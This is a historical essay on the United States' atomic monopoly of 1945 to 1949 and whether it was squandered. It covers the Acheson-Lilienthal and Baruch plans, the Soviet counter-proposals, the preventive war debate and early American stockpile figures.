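# The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a squandered technological lead

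## The American atomic monopoly and the charge that it was wasted

From August 1945 until 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had built them during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, a secret programme with British and Canadian partners, and had dropped two on Japan. This atomic monopoly ended when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb, which the Americans called Joe-1. During those four years, the wartime allies became enemies and agreed no treaty on atomic weapons. Critics have therefore accused the United States of squandering its lead, and the first did so while the lead still existed. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, also examines the episode for lessons about forecasting newer technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

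### What an atomic bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, the reaction grows by itself. A bomb therefore has to keep its core below the critical point until the moment of use and then push it past that point very fast. Time's 1945 article *Atomic Age* explained to the public that the core will still blow itself apart too early unless a jacket of heavy material, the tamper, holds it together until the explosion is well under way.

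Very few substances can form the core of an atomic bomb. The two that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium, known as fissile materials, and each is obtained by a different industrial process.

Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, whose nucleus has the same 92 protons and three more neutrons. Since chemical behaviour depends on the protons, no chemical process of the time could separate the two. An enrichment plant has to use the tiny difference in weight, for example by repeatedly pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, where each pass slightly increases the share of uranium-235. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction in uranium fuel. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract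 it, but they have to work by remote control because the used fuel is highly radioactive. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

Designing the bomb was hard. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's own account of the project, written by the physicist Henry D. Smyth, describes theorists who had to work out a design while uranium-235 and plutonium were virtually unavailable. They could not test a small bomb first, because there is no explosion below the critical mass. A modest number of very good people could still do much of this work with calculations and laboratory experiments, but making the material required mines, enormous factories and a great deal of electricity. Nobody knew beforehand which process would succeed, so the Americans pursued four ways of separating uranium as well as the plutonium route. Gordin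 reports that the physicists tended to think the secret of the bomb was the physics, which in his judgment was not especially difficult, while engineers such as General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it was the industry.

The American lead rested mostly on plants and ore, which another large state could acquire if it was willing to pay, and after Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb could be built. Secrecy might have preserved the lead if it had rested on a formula. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

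### From the first test to the Soviet bomb

The main dates, several of them from the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, are these:

- 16 July 1945: The United States explodes the first atomic device, in New Mexico.
- 24 July 1945: At the Potsdam conference President Harry Truman hints to Joseph Stalin that he has a new weapon.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan surrenders within a week of the second attack.
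- November 1945: The American, British and Canadian leaders agree in Washington on an approach to international control.
- December 1945: In Moscow the Soviet Union accepts a United Nations atomic commission, on condition that it answers to the Security Council on security matters.
- March 1946: The American army sets up Strategic Air Command, its long-range bomber force.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations.
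- 31 December 1946: The Soviet Union abstains in the vote on the plan.
- January 1947: A civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over the American programme from the army.
- 6 November 1947: The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declares that the secret of the bomb has long ceased to be one.
- 24 February 1948: Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia.
- June 1948: The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin, and American and British aircraft begin to supply the city.
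- 4 April 1949: The United States, Canada and ten European countries sign the North Atlantic Treaty.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb.
- 23 September 1949: Truman announces the Soviet explosion to the public.

### Monopoly, superiority and delivery

In 1949 the United States lost its nuclear monopoly but kept its nuclear superiority. It still had many more weapons than the Soviet Union and could deliver more of them. People who say that America "lost its lead" that year usually confuse monopoly with superiority. In 1963 Time's *Defense* still called American strength overwhelming, while granting that the perfect monopoly of the late 1940s was gone.

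The value of nuclear superiority is also disputed. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues from the historical record that no American president who faced the prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. If that is right, the monopoly was a different kind of asset from the superiority that followed it, and a large stockpile after 1949 was poor compensation for its loss. However, the argument applies only when the weaker side can land a bomb on the stronger one.

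Delivering an atomic bomb takes an aircraft that can carry several tons over a great distance, a base within range, trained crews and some idea of where the targets are. The Americans were short of these for much of the monopoly, and Battle (2026) argues in *Atomic Cowboys* that before 1950 they had little means of using their nuclear advantage. Even successful delivery might not have decided a war. The historian David Holloway cites a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, which concluded in May 1949 that the Soviet Union would survive as an enemy even if atomic bombs fell on seventy of its cities.

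The date by which the Soviet Union could bomb the United States depends on how one defines that ability. NSC-68, the American policy paper of April 1950 excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, credited the Soviet Union with already having aircraft able to deliver the bomb. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, dates Soviet planes capable of bombing America to 1954 and the first test of an intercontinental missile to 1957. The two sources probably disagree less than they appear to, since a bomber that could reach an American city but lacked the fuel to return might meet only one definition. Either way, the test of August 1949 did not make New York as vulnerable as Moscow had been since 1945. London and Paris had less time before they became vulnerable because they were much closer to Soviet airfields.

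The forecasts showed the same confusion. Gordin points out that an American expert who predicted "five years" might have meant the time until a Soviet reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or a force able to hit the American heartland, and that most forecasters never said which.

### What "squandered" can mean

Six months into the monopoly, a group at Yale University was already asking what to do with it. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) assumed that the Soviet Union would have the bomb before long, and asked whether the United States could make some significant use of its position "while it lasts". Arnold Wolfers, who wrote the chapter on relations with the Soviet Union, predicted that if an atomic war came after the monopoly had ended, more people might ask whether "sentimentality, complacency or ignorance" had cost the country an opportunity that would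 never recur. Critics later made this accusation even though no such war had occurred, and they wanted opposite things.

Some critics argue that the United States wasted its lead by failing to trade it for a lasting agreement. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) describes how Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led the 1946 push for international control, and suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if he had succeeded. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on atomic energy during the war, had already made a similar complaint in October 1947, when he wrote that two years had passed without appreciable progress towards a settlement. He thought that after another six months without progress, events would more likely than not slip out of the control of both governments.

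Such a trade would have required the United States to give up its lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Acheson's committee sent up in March 1946, acknowledged this. According to the Atomic Archive's text, once the plan was in full operation, the United States would have lost nearly everything that gave it its preferred position, and no nation would have owned atomic weapons, fissile material or the plants that make it.

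Wolfers thought the United States could get very little in exchange for its atomic advantage. It could scrap its bombs and factories in return for a promise that nobody else would build any, but the knowledge would survive, and the first country to cheat would gain a monopoly. It could reveal its secrets in return for a Soviet promise not to use them, but that would require the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority. It could hand its bombs to a United Nations police force, but in a Soviet-American war each side would rush to seize the bombs within reach, so the advantage would depend on where the force kept them. Wolfers concluded that no country would concede much for an advantage that was about to expire, and that the United States should use the time to prepare agreements for a world with two atomic powers. His reasoning is hard to fault on immediate, all-or-nothing exchanges, but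 it has less force against a deal in stages, which Acheson's committee had in mind. Wolfers himself allowed that releasing secrets gradually might win some Soviet tolerance for experiments with inspection.

Other critics thought that America had been too gentle and wanted the government to use the bomb to extract concessions while the Soviet Union had none. In an October 1948 speech reported in Papers Past's *Churchill Speaks Out*, Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, said that if the Soviet government wanted atomic energy under international control, it should first release its grip on its satellites. Some critics went further. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews a book by the political scientist George Quester that asks why the United States did not use threats or war to remain the only atomic power. Quester's chapter on the advocates of preventive war,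 an attack now because the balance will be worse later, covers the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Churchill, Groves, the mathematician John von Neumann and Szilard, who evidently held both complaints. Russell was ready to see a one-sided atomic war threatened, and if necessary fought, to make a two-sided one impossible.

Wolfers had also answered this in advance. The United States was never going to bomb Russia over democracy in Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders knew it, so hinting at the bomb would only make them stubborn. A real ultimatum might force them to sign an agreement, but it would not stop them from going back to work on a bomb afterwards. That would take conquest and an occupation, which Americans did not want to undertake.

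A third, less famous complaint is that the United States failed to use the time to prepare for other countries having the bomb. This preparation did not require Stalin's consent. The country was about to build houses, factories and dams on a huge scale after the war, and Bernard Brodie, the editor of *The Absolute Weapon*, urged an immediate study of how to place them so that an atomic attack would do less damage. He called this "vulnerability control". Placing factories this way in 1946 would have been cheap compared with moving them ten years later.

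The United States was also short of ground troops during its atomic monopoly. *The Forrestal Diaries* (Forrestal, 1951), the papers of the first secretary of defense, records a National Security Council meeting on 12 February 1948 about possibly sending an American force to Greece, where the government was fighting a communist insurgency. Forrestal thought the largest unit the country could send without too much commotion was a Marine regimental combat team. George Marshall, the secretary of state, said that the United States was playing with fire while it had nothing to put it out with. A briefing for Truman six days later projected that the army would be 165,000 men short by the end of the year. The editor of the diaries remarks that atomic bombers were no substitute for ground troops in Palestine or Korea.

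### The case that the lead was well used

The opposing view is that the monopoly quietly shielded Western Europe while it recovered. Churchill made this case most strongly in his speech of 31 March 1949, which the National Churchill Museum's *MIT Mid-Century Convocation* gives in full. He said it was certain that without the American bomb Europe would already "have been communized and London under bombardment". He cited the bomb alongside Marshall Aid, the American programme of economic help, and the new Atlantic alliance. On this reading, the monopoly gave weak governments four years to become stable, and that benefit lasted after the monopoly ended.

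Churchill was more certain than the evidence allows, because his claim depends on whether Stalin would have ordered an invasion that never happened. In 1946, Wolfers found no evidence that the Russians would have acted more aggressively if America had had no bomb. The monopoly also did not prevent the coup in Prague or the blockade of Berlin. Still, the American government believed that the bomb offered protection. The Department of Energy attributes the government's refusal to give it up without firm controls to fear of Soviet troops in Europe at a time when American forces were rapidly going home. Even Churchill did not think this protection was enough, and he warned in the same speech that the time for reaching a settlement was limited.

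These uses of the lead conflict with one another. A government cannot rely on its bombs for protection after trading them away, and threatening a rival with them makes it harder to negotiate their abolition. Showing that the United States passed up one use therefore proves little, since it may have done so to pursue another. Preparation at home is the exception, because it was compatible with every other policy.

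A fair verdict depends on what was feasible at the time and what people then knew. Feasibility rules out agreements that Stalin would not have signed on any terms, as well as wars that American voters and the American army could not have sustained. Officials in Washington also did not know that the Soviet Union would test its first bomb in August 1949. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) said Russia was unlikely to have atomic weapons in quantity for eight to fifteen years, and an official who believed that had some excuse for patience.

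This excuse is only partly convincing, because other estimates in circulation, as Gordin shows, ran as low as two years, and few informed people expected the monopoly to be permanent. The charge of waste is therefore strongest for measures that the United States could have taken alone and that were worth taking whether the lead lasted four years or fifteen. Brodie's study of where to put the new factories easily meets that standard. A grand bargain with Stalin would have required his agreement, and whether he was willing to give it is a question about the negotiations of 1946.

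## The offer of international control

The negotiations of 1946 drew on ideas that were already two years old. In May 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged British Prime Minister Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. He made the same appeal to President Franklin Roosevelt in August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Bohr had little of a plan. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not discuss verification, raw materials, the order of steps or the fate of existing plants and weapons.

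Bohr persuaded neither Churchill nor Roosevelt. Churchill thought Bohr had come close to "mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt, who disliked contradicting people to their faces, let Bohr leave believing he had impressed him, but mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

In September 1944 two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended that the United States share its science, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and accept inspection by an international organisation.

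Stimson took another year to change his mind. In December 1944 he wanted a real concession from the Soviet Union, such as a more liberal regime at home, in return for any atomic information, and he still insisted on this in July 1945. By the time he wrote his memorandum of 11 September 1945, he had concluded that the Soviet government would never make such a concession. He now proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would refrain from developing atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb.

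Stimson put this to the cabinet later that month, just before he retired. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, favoured an approach to Moscow, and Forrestal, then secretary of the navy, opposed it. Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to hand the Soviets the bomb itself. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this misunderstanding to the listeners' unfamiliarity with the subject as well as Stimson's lack of clarity. They also consider the covenant poorly thought out because it had neither safeguards nor penalties. In surveys that September, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.

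Bush supplied some of the missing structure in November 1945 with a plan in stages. The countries would first share basic science through a United Nations agency, then admit inspectors and gradually exchange information about their raw materials and plants. At the end, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a version of this plan to the Moscow conference in December. He left out key passages on the stages, which upset Truman, and later had to restore them. Truman had by then publicly committed the country to the principle of international control. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks this weakened Truman's bargaining position, since he had asked for nothing in return.

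### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

The first detailed proposal came from five consultants whom Acheson's committee appointed in January 1946. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the group about atomic energy and drafted much of the report. The other three were industrial executives. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants started from the popular idea of a ban enforced by inspectors, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work.

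If every country promised not to make bombs but kept its own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, a plant that was obeying the treaty would look much like one that was about to break it, because most of the steps in turning ore into a bomb are also needed to produce nuclear power. Inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. They would have to cover every stage, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They would also have to know the industry as well as the people who ran it, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

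Inspection also raised human difficulties. The consultants cited an estimate that one porous-barrier plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and someone would have to keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

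The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Governments and private firms could keep the rest, including medical work, small research reactors and, eventually, power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority. The scheme was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield material for bombs, but only for someone who already has uranium.

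Ownership made a violation easy to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine was illegal whatever its purpose, and other countries could act at once without proving a motive. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They also expected the Authority to be good at detecting violations, because its staff would be doing the same kind of work as any violator and because developing a new technology would attract better people than policing it. The consultants hoped that once the Authority controlled the materials, it would need little systematic inspection beyond the search for ore.

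The consultants accepted that a government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and that no United Nations guard would be strong enough to stop it. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others could take over theirs. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and countries would then begin an arms race from roughly equal positions. The scheme therefore offered protection against surprise attack but could not guarantee against atomic war. Most countries would have been much safer than before, while the United States would have given up sole possession of the bomb in return for advance warning that another country was trying to get one.

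One part of the plan, the "denaturing" of reactor fuel, rested on a false hope. The consultants wanted countries to be able to run their own power stations, but reactor fuel can also serve as bomb material. They therefore suggested that the Authority mix the fuel with another isotope of the same element. The fuel would still work in a reactor but would not explode by any method then known, and, as with natural uranium, chemistry could not separate the isotopes. The consultants admitted that a country with a large plant and skilled engineers could separate them. They thought a government that diverted the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

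On 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) released a statement from Manhattan Project scientists because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could provide. Zaidi and Dafoe consider denaturing a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out. Without it, power stations would count as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own all of them, rather than the half or so that the consultants expected, or else go back to inspecting on a large scale. Relying on denaturing was a serious mistake but probably not fatal to the plan, since nobody was going to license a power station for several years and the control of mines did not depend on denaturing.

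The assumption that uranium was scarce mattered more. Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that by the 1950s uranium ore had proved more plentiful than believed, so owning all the mines was no longer practical. Even a successful agreement based on owning them would have had to be reworked within about a decade.

### What Baruch changed

In March 1946, Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the new United Nations commission, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. The plan he presented on 14 June kept the Authority but departed from the consultants' version in four ways:

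- Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which according to Zaidi and Dafoe included possible atomic attack. The consultants had proposed no penalties, and OSTI's *international control*, a Department of Energy history, attributes their silence to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.
- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for an atomic violation.
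- The scheme would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the American bombs would go at the end. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarises the condition: the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.
- Private companies would do the mining and refining. The Authority would own only what was potentially dangerous to world security and would license or inspect the rest.

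The sources disagree about how much Baruch changed the plan. OSTI counts enforcement as the one major change, while Zaidi and Dafoe also stress the stages and the greater role for business. Baruch made the order of the stages more rigid, but that order was largely in place before him, so he was less original here than his critics suggested. The consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The change to mining deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it weakened the plan's warning signal. Once private companies can mine uranium legally, an inspector who finds a mine has to ask again what the ore is for.

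Baruch wanted penalties because, as he said in his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the terror of a weapon had never stopped men from using it. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw why abolishing the veto might not help. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, and no veto could prevent them. If they were unwilling to fight, a majority vote would not make them willing. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to retreat.

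The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States and its friends dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". Such a body would decide every day where to send surveyors and put reactors, long before any question of punishing a violation arose. Baruch's demand therefore gained the United States almost nothing and gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse.

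### Gromyko's answer and the problem of going first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) barred every party from making or using atomic weapons and required each to destroy its existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would set the penalties for violations in its own law. Two committees under the Security Council, with the veto intact, would arrange exchanges of information and see that countries kept the agreement.

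Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they proposed taking the steps toward it in opposite orders. The table follows the American order, using the steps in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch's rule that the bombs be given up last.

| Step | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | Where a collapse leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Some secret theory, mostly about peaceful uses | Nothing comparable | The United States has all its bombs and plants. The Soviet programme may have saved some time. |
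| The Authority starts work and surveys uranium | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, and access to its ore | Access to its territory, which reveals its ore and probably its progress | The United States has all its bombs and plants and knows much more about its rival. The Soviet Union has more science and fewer secrets. |
| The Authority takes over production | Its plants and industrial know-how | The right to build plants of its own | Each country can seize the plants on its soil. The United States still has bombs. |
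| The bombs go | Its bombs, its weapons laboratory and its designs | Its remaining chance of a national bomb | Both have access to similar plants, but only the Americans have built bombs before. |

Gromyko's sequence would have produced the opposite imbalance. After three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, though it would still know how to make them. The Soviet Union would have given only a promise that nobody could yet check, and if the talks on control failed, it could carry on with whatever it was building in secret. American officials had good reason to reject this sequence.

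Henry Wallace explained the Soviet position in a letter to Truman in July 1946, and his criticism became public in September. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific and technical progress, and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately, on the terms that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could withdraw after the early stages having lost very little.

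Wallace was right about the cards but left out what the United States would disclose before the survey began. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United Nations commission needed could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year atomic weapons program by as much as a year. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build the weapons in five years. The United States was thus accepting a modest and irreversible loss at the start. The Soviet loss would have been larger and just as irreversible, because foreign geologists would still know where the country's uranium was.

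The consultants wrote that a breakdown partway through the plan would still leave the United States "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They meant to reassure Americans, but the document was public, and anyone in Moscow could read it. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan why the Americans should be able to keep making bombs through most of the process.

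The United States could have narrowed the gap by offering to stop producing bombs and bomb material on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began, and to admit the Authority's staff to its plants at the same time. A halt is reversible, so the Americans would still have been protected against bad faith. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme allowed for this, since it let the president and Congress decide when to end production. American generals would probably have objected, because the country had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946.

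Even a halt would not have solved the hardest part of the problem. To reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb, inspectors would have had to see Soviet mines, laboratories and factories, and their findings would have given anyone who received them a list of targets. The Soviet Union could accept that risk only if the United States had no bombs, but the United States was willing to give up its bombs only after the inspectors had finished. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the existence of the Soviet state. Smaller steps and better timing could have reduced the danger during the transition, but one side or the other would still have had to accept some of it.

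### The talks and the vote

The American government also undermined its own offer. On 1 and 25 July 1946, only weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on a fleet of warships. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the tests as a product of rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted a larger role in atomic weapons. The Soviet delegates had no reason to interpret them so charitably, since the United States was demonstrating the bomb before the world's press while offering to give it up. The tests cannot have caused the deadlock, because Gromyko had presented his counter-proposal before the first one, but they made Baruch's sincerity easier to question.

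By then neither government expected much from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviet Union also wanted good publicity, and any information it could get about the American programme.

Soviet documents support much of this. Holloway's commentary on the cables between Stalin and Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, shows the Soviet position changing in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October, Skobeltsyn complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose all verification. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then attacked the Baruch Plan before the General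 Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. On 7 November, he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that atomic energy inspection be separate from inspection of ordinary arms reductions, which would be temporary.

The Soviet position had changed, at least formally. The June draft had offered little beyond a ban, but by November Stalin had approved inspectors. However, Holloway warns against reading the cables as evidence that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, and proposing a sensible-looking alternative served that purpose whether or not he meant it.

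The Americans did not test whether he did. On 5 December, Baruch submitted his proposals for the commission's final report, and at the end of the month the commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had already cabled the main findings to Moscow. One of them, in the translation published by the Wilson Center (1946), was that a ban on atomic weapons would not be enough and had to be part of a treaty that set up a complete system of control. A news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko renewing his demand for an early ban on the day of the vote.

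The abstentions could not stop the report in the commission, but the plan needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the Security Council sent the question back in March 1947, and the commission produced a second report that September. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet test. The order of steps remained in dispute throughout. In November 1948 the Soviet government was still instructing its diplomats that quotas for atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons.

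### Whether a better offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, and that removing one or two would not have changed the result. They list the problem of stages, the clash between inspection and security, weak support in both governments, growing hostility over Europe and Iran, and confused policymaking in Washington. On their account, a clearer American policy would probably have failed too. The circumstances that might have led to agreement were remote, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power or rough equality of arms between the two sides. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

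The best argument for this view is Stalin's attitude to the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, describe him as fully committed to his own bomb after August 1945. He seems not to have feared the weapon or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. When he spoke of scientific exchange, he meant getting information out of the Americans. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

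Gromyko's testimony is weighty but not conclusive. He was recalling events from four decades earlier, and he had been a diplomat with little freedom to act under Stalin, who decided atomic questions himself. He added that Stalin understood Truman would never give up atomic weapons. If so, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, and the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would give up its bombs last, did nothing to change that expectation. The Carnegie Endowment offers a simpler explanation, that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept limits, but this fits 1946 poorly, when Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor.

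Oppenheimer did not blame Moscow alone. According to Summerscales, he regarded the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and he criticised the United States for relying on United Nations forums that had no real diplomatic power and never taking the matter directly to the top Soviet leaders. He also complained that American politicians preached openness while guarding their atomic secrets.

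The missed opportunity was arguably an early, direct approach to Moscow. Bohr wanted one in 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and Stalin had not yet launched his crash programme. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the American project. Stimson's proposed covenant would have been raised with Moscow that September in talks among only three governments, with no audience of small countries to play to. Baruch made his offer in June 1946, after a spy scandal in February and months of quarrels over Turkey and Iran, and he made it in public, where either side would lose face by giving way.

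An earlier approach would have avoided some of these obstacles but not others. Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project during the war, so Stalin would have learned less from a frank announcement than Bohr imagined. Neither Bohr nor Stimson had solved the problem of verification, and Stalin disliked foreign inspectors as much in 1944 as in 1946. At most, a private approach could plausibly have improved the atmosphere for the same argument over who should go first. Stimson's approach, in September 1945, would also have come after Hiroshima and Stalin's decision to build a bomb, so Bohr's proposal had the better chance, though still a small one.

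A more generous offer in 1946 was still worth making. The United States would have given up almost nothing by dropping its attack on the veto, and it could have halted bomb production during the survey and resumed it later. Stalin would probably have refused even an offer that required both sides to make concessions at the same time, but his response would have shown the American government whether he objected to the terms or to any agreement at all. The evidence does not support a stronger claim that a bargain was lost.

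American officials had little interest in such experiments because they thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly in early 1946 directly to Groves. Baruch and his advisers considered their plan the most that the country could safely offer. If it failed, they expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades, and they were content with that outcome. A failed negotiation is tolerable to someone who expects a twenty-year lead, but Bush and Conant had expected only four years in 1944, and on that estimate failure meant keeping an asset that would soon lose most of its value.

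A better forecast would probably have led the Americans to concede more, but it would not have made the Soviets more willing to accept. Wolfers's point about expiring advantages applied fully to Stalin, who thought he could catch up.

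## The arsenal, atomic threats and the preventive war debate

After the talks on international control failed, the United States kept its bombs and had two other ways to use its lead. It could press the Soviet Union for concessions or go to war before the Soviets had a bomb. Both options depended on how many bombs existed and how fast the Air Force could drop them, which very few people in the American government knew for most of the monopoly.

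### How large the arsenal was

Historians work with two sets of stockpile figures. The lower, official set comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The higher, older set appears in a reference table by Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs in stock, Department of Energy | Bombs built that year, Department of Energy | Bombs in stock, Gartner |
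|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

The date of the count may account for part of the gap. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002) dates the nine bombs of 1946 to June, and the two explosions at Bikini the next month would have left seven. But dates cannot explain the gap for 1948, because Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the stockpile at 56 in January 1949, which is close to the official 50 and about half of 110. The two series probably count different things. An estimate made by dividing the fissile material produced by the amount in one bomb would include cores that lacked the other parts of a bomb. This is an inference, but missing parts were a problem in these years, and the official series is safer to use.

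Even the official figures make the arsenal look readier than it was. On 3 April 1947, Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and his fellow commissioners went to the White House to brief Truman, who had been president for almost two years. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the commission, describes the meeting. The commissioners gave Truman a short report that left a blank for the number of bombs for which all the parts existed, because they thought the number too secret to write down. Lilienthal told him the number, which was probably seven, and Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian assembly teams had broken up, and that the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished their training.

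The factories were in poor shape too. Three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had made the plutonium for the wartime programme. Running them hard in 1945 had caused their graphite blocks to swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium and carried the cooling water. Engineers feared all three might become unusable within a few years. Early in 1946 the army shut down the oldest to keep it in reserve, and the operators ran the other two at reduced power. Plutonium production fell to a fraction of the wartime rate. The chemical plants that extracted the plutonium also pumped the leftover uranium into waste tanks, although the commission was short of ore and got most of it from a single mine in the Belgian Congo.

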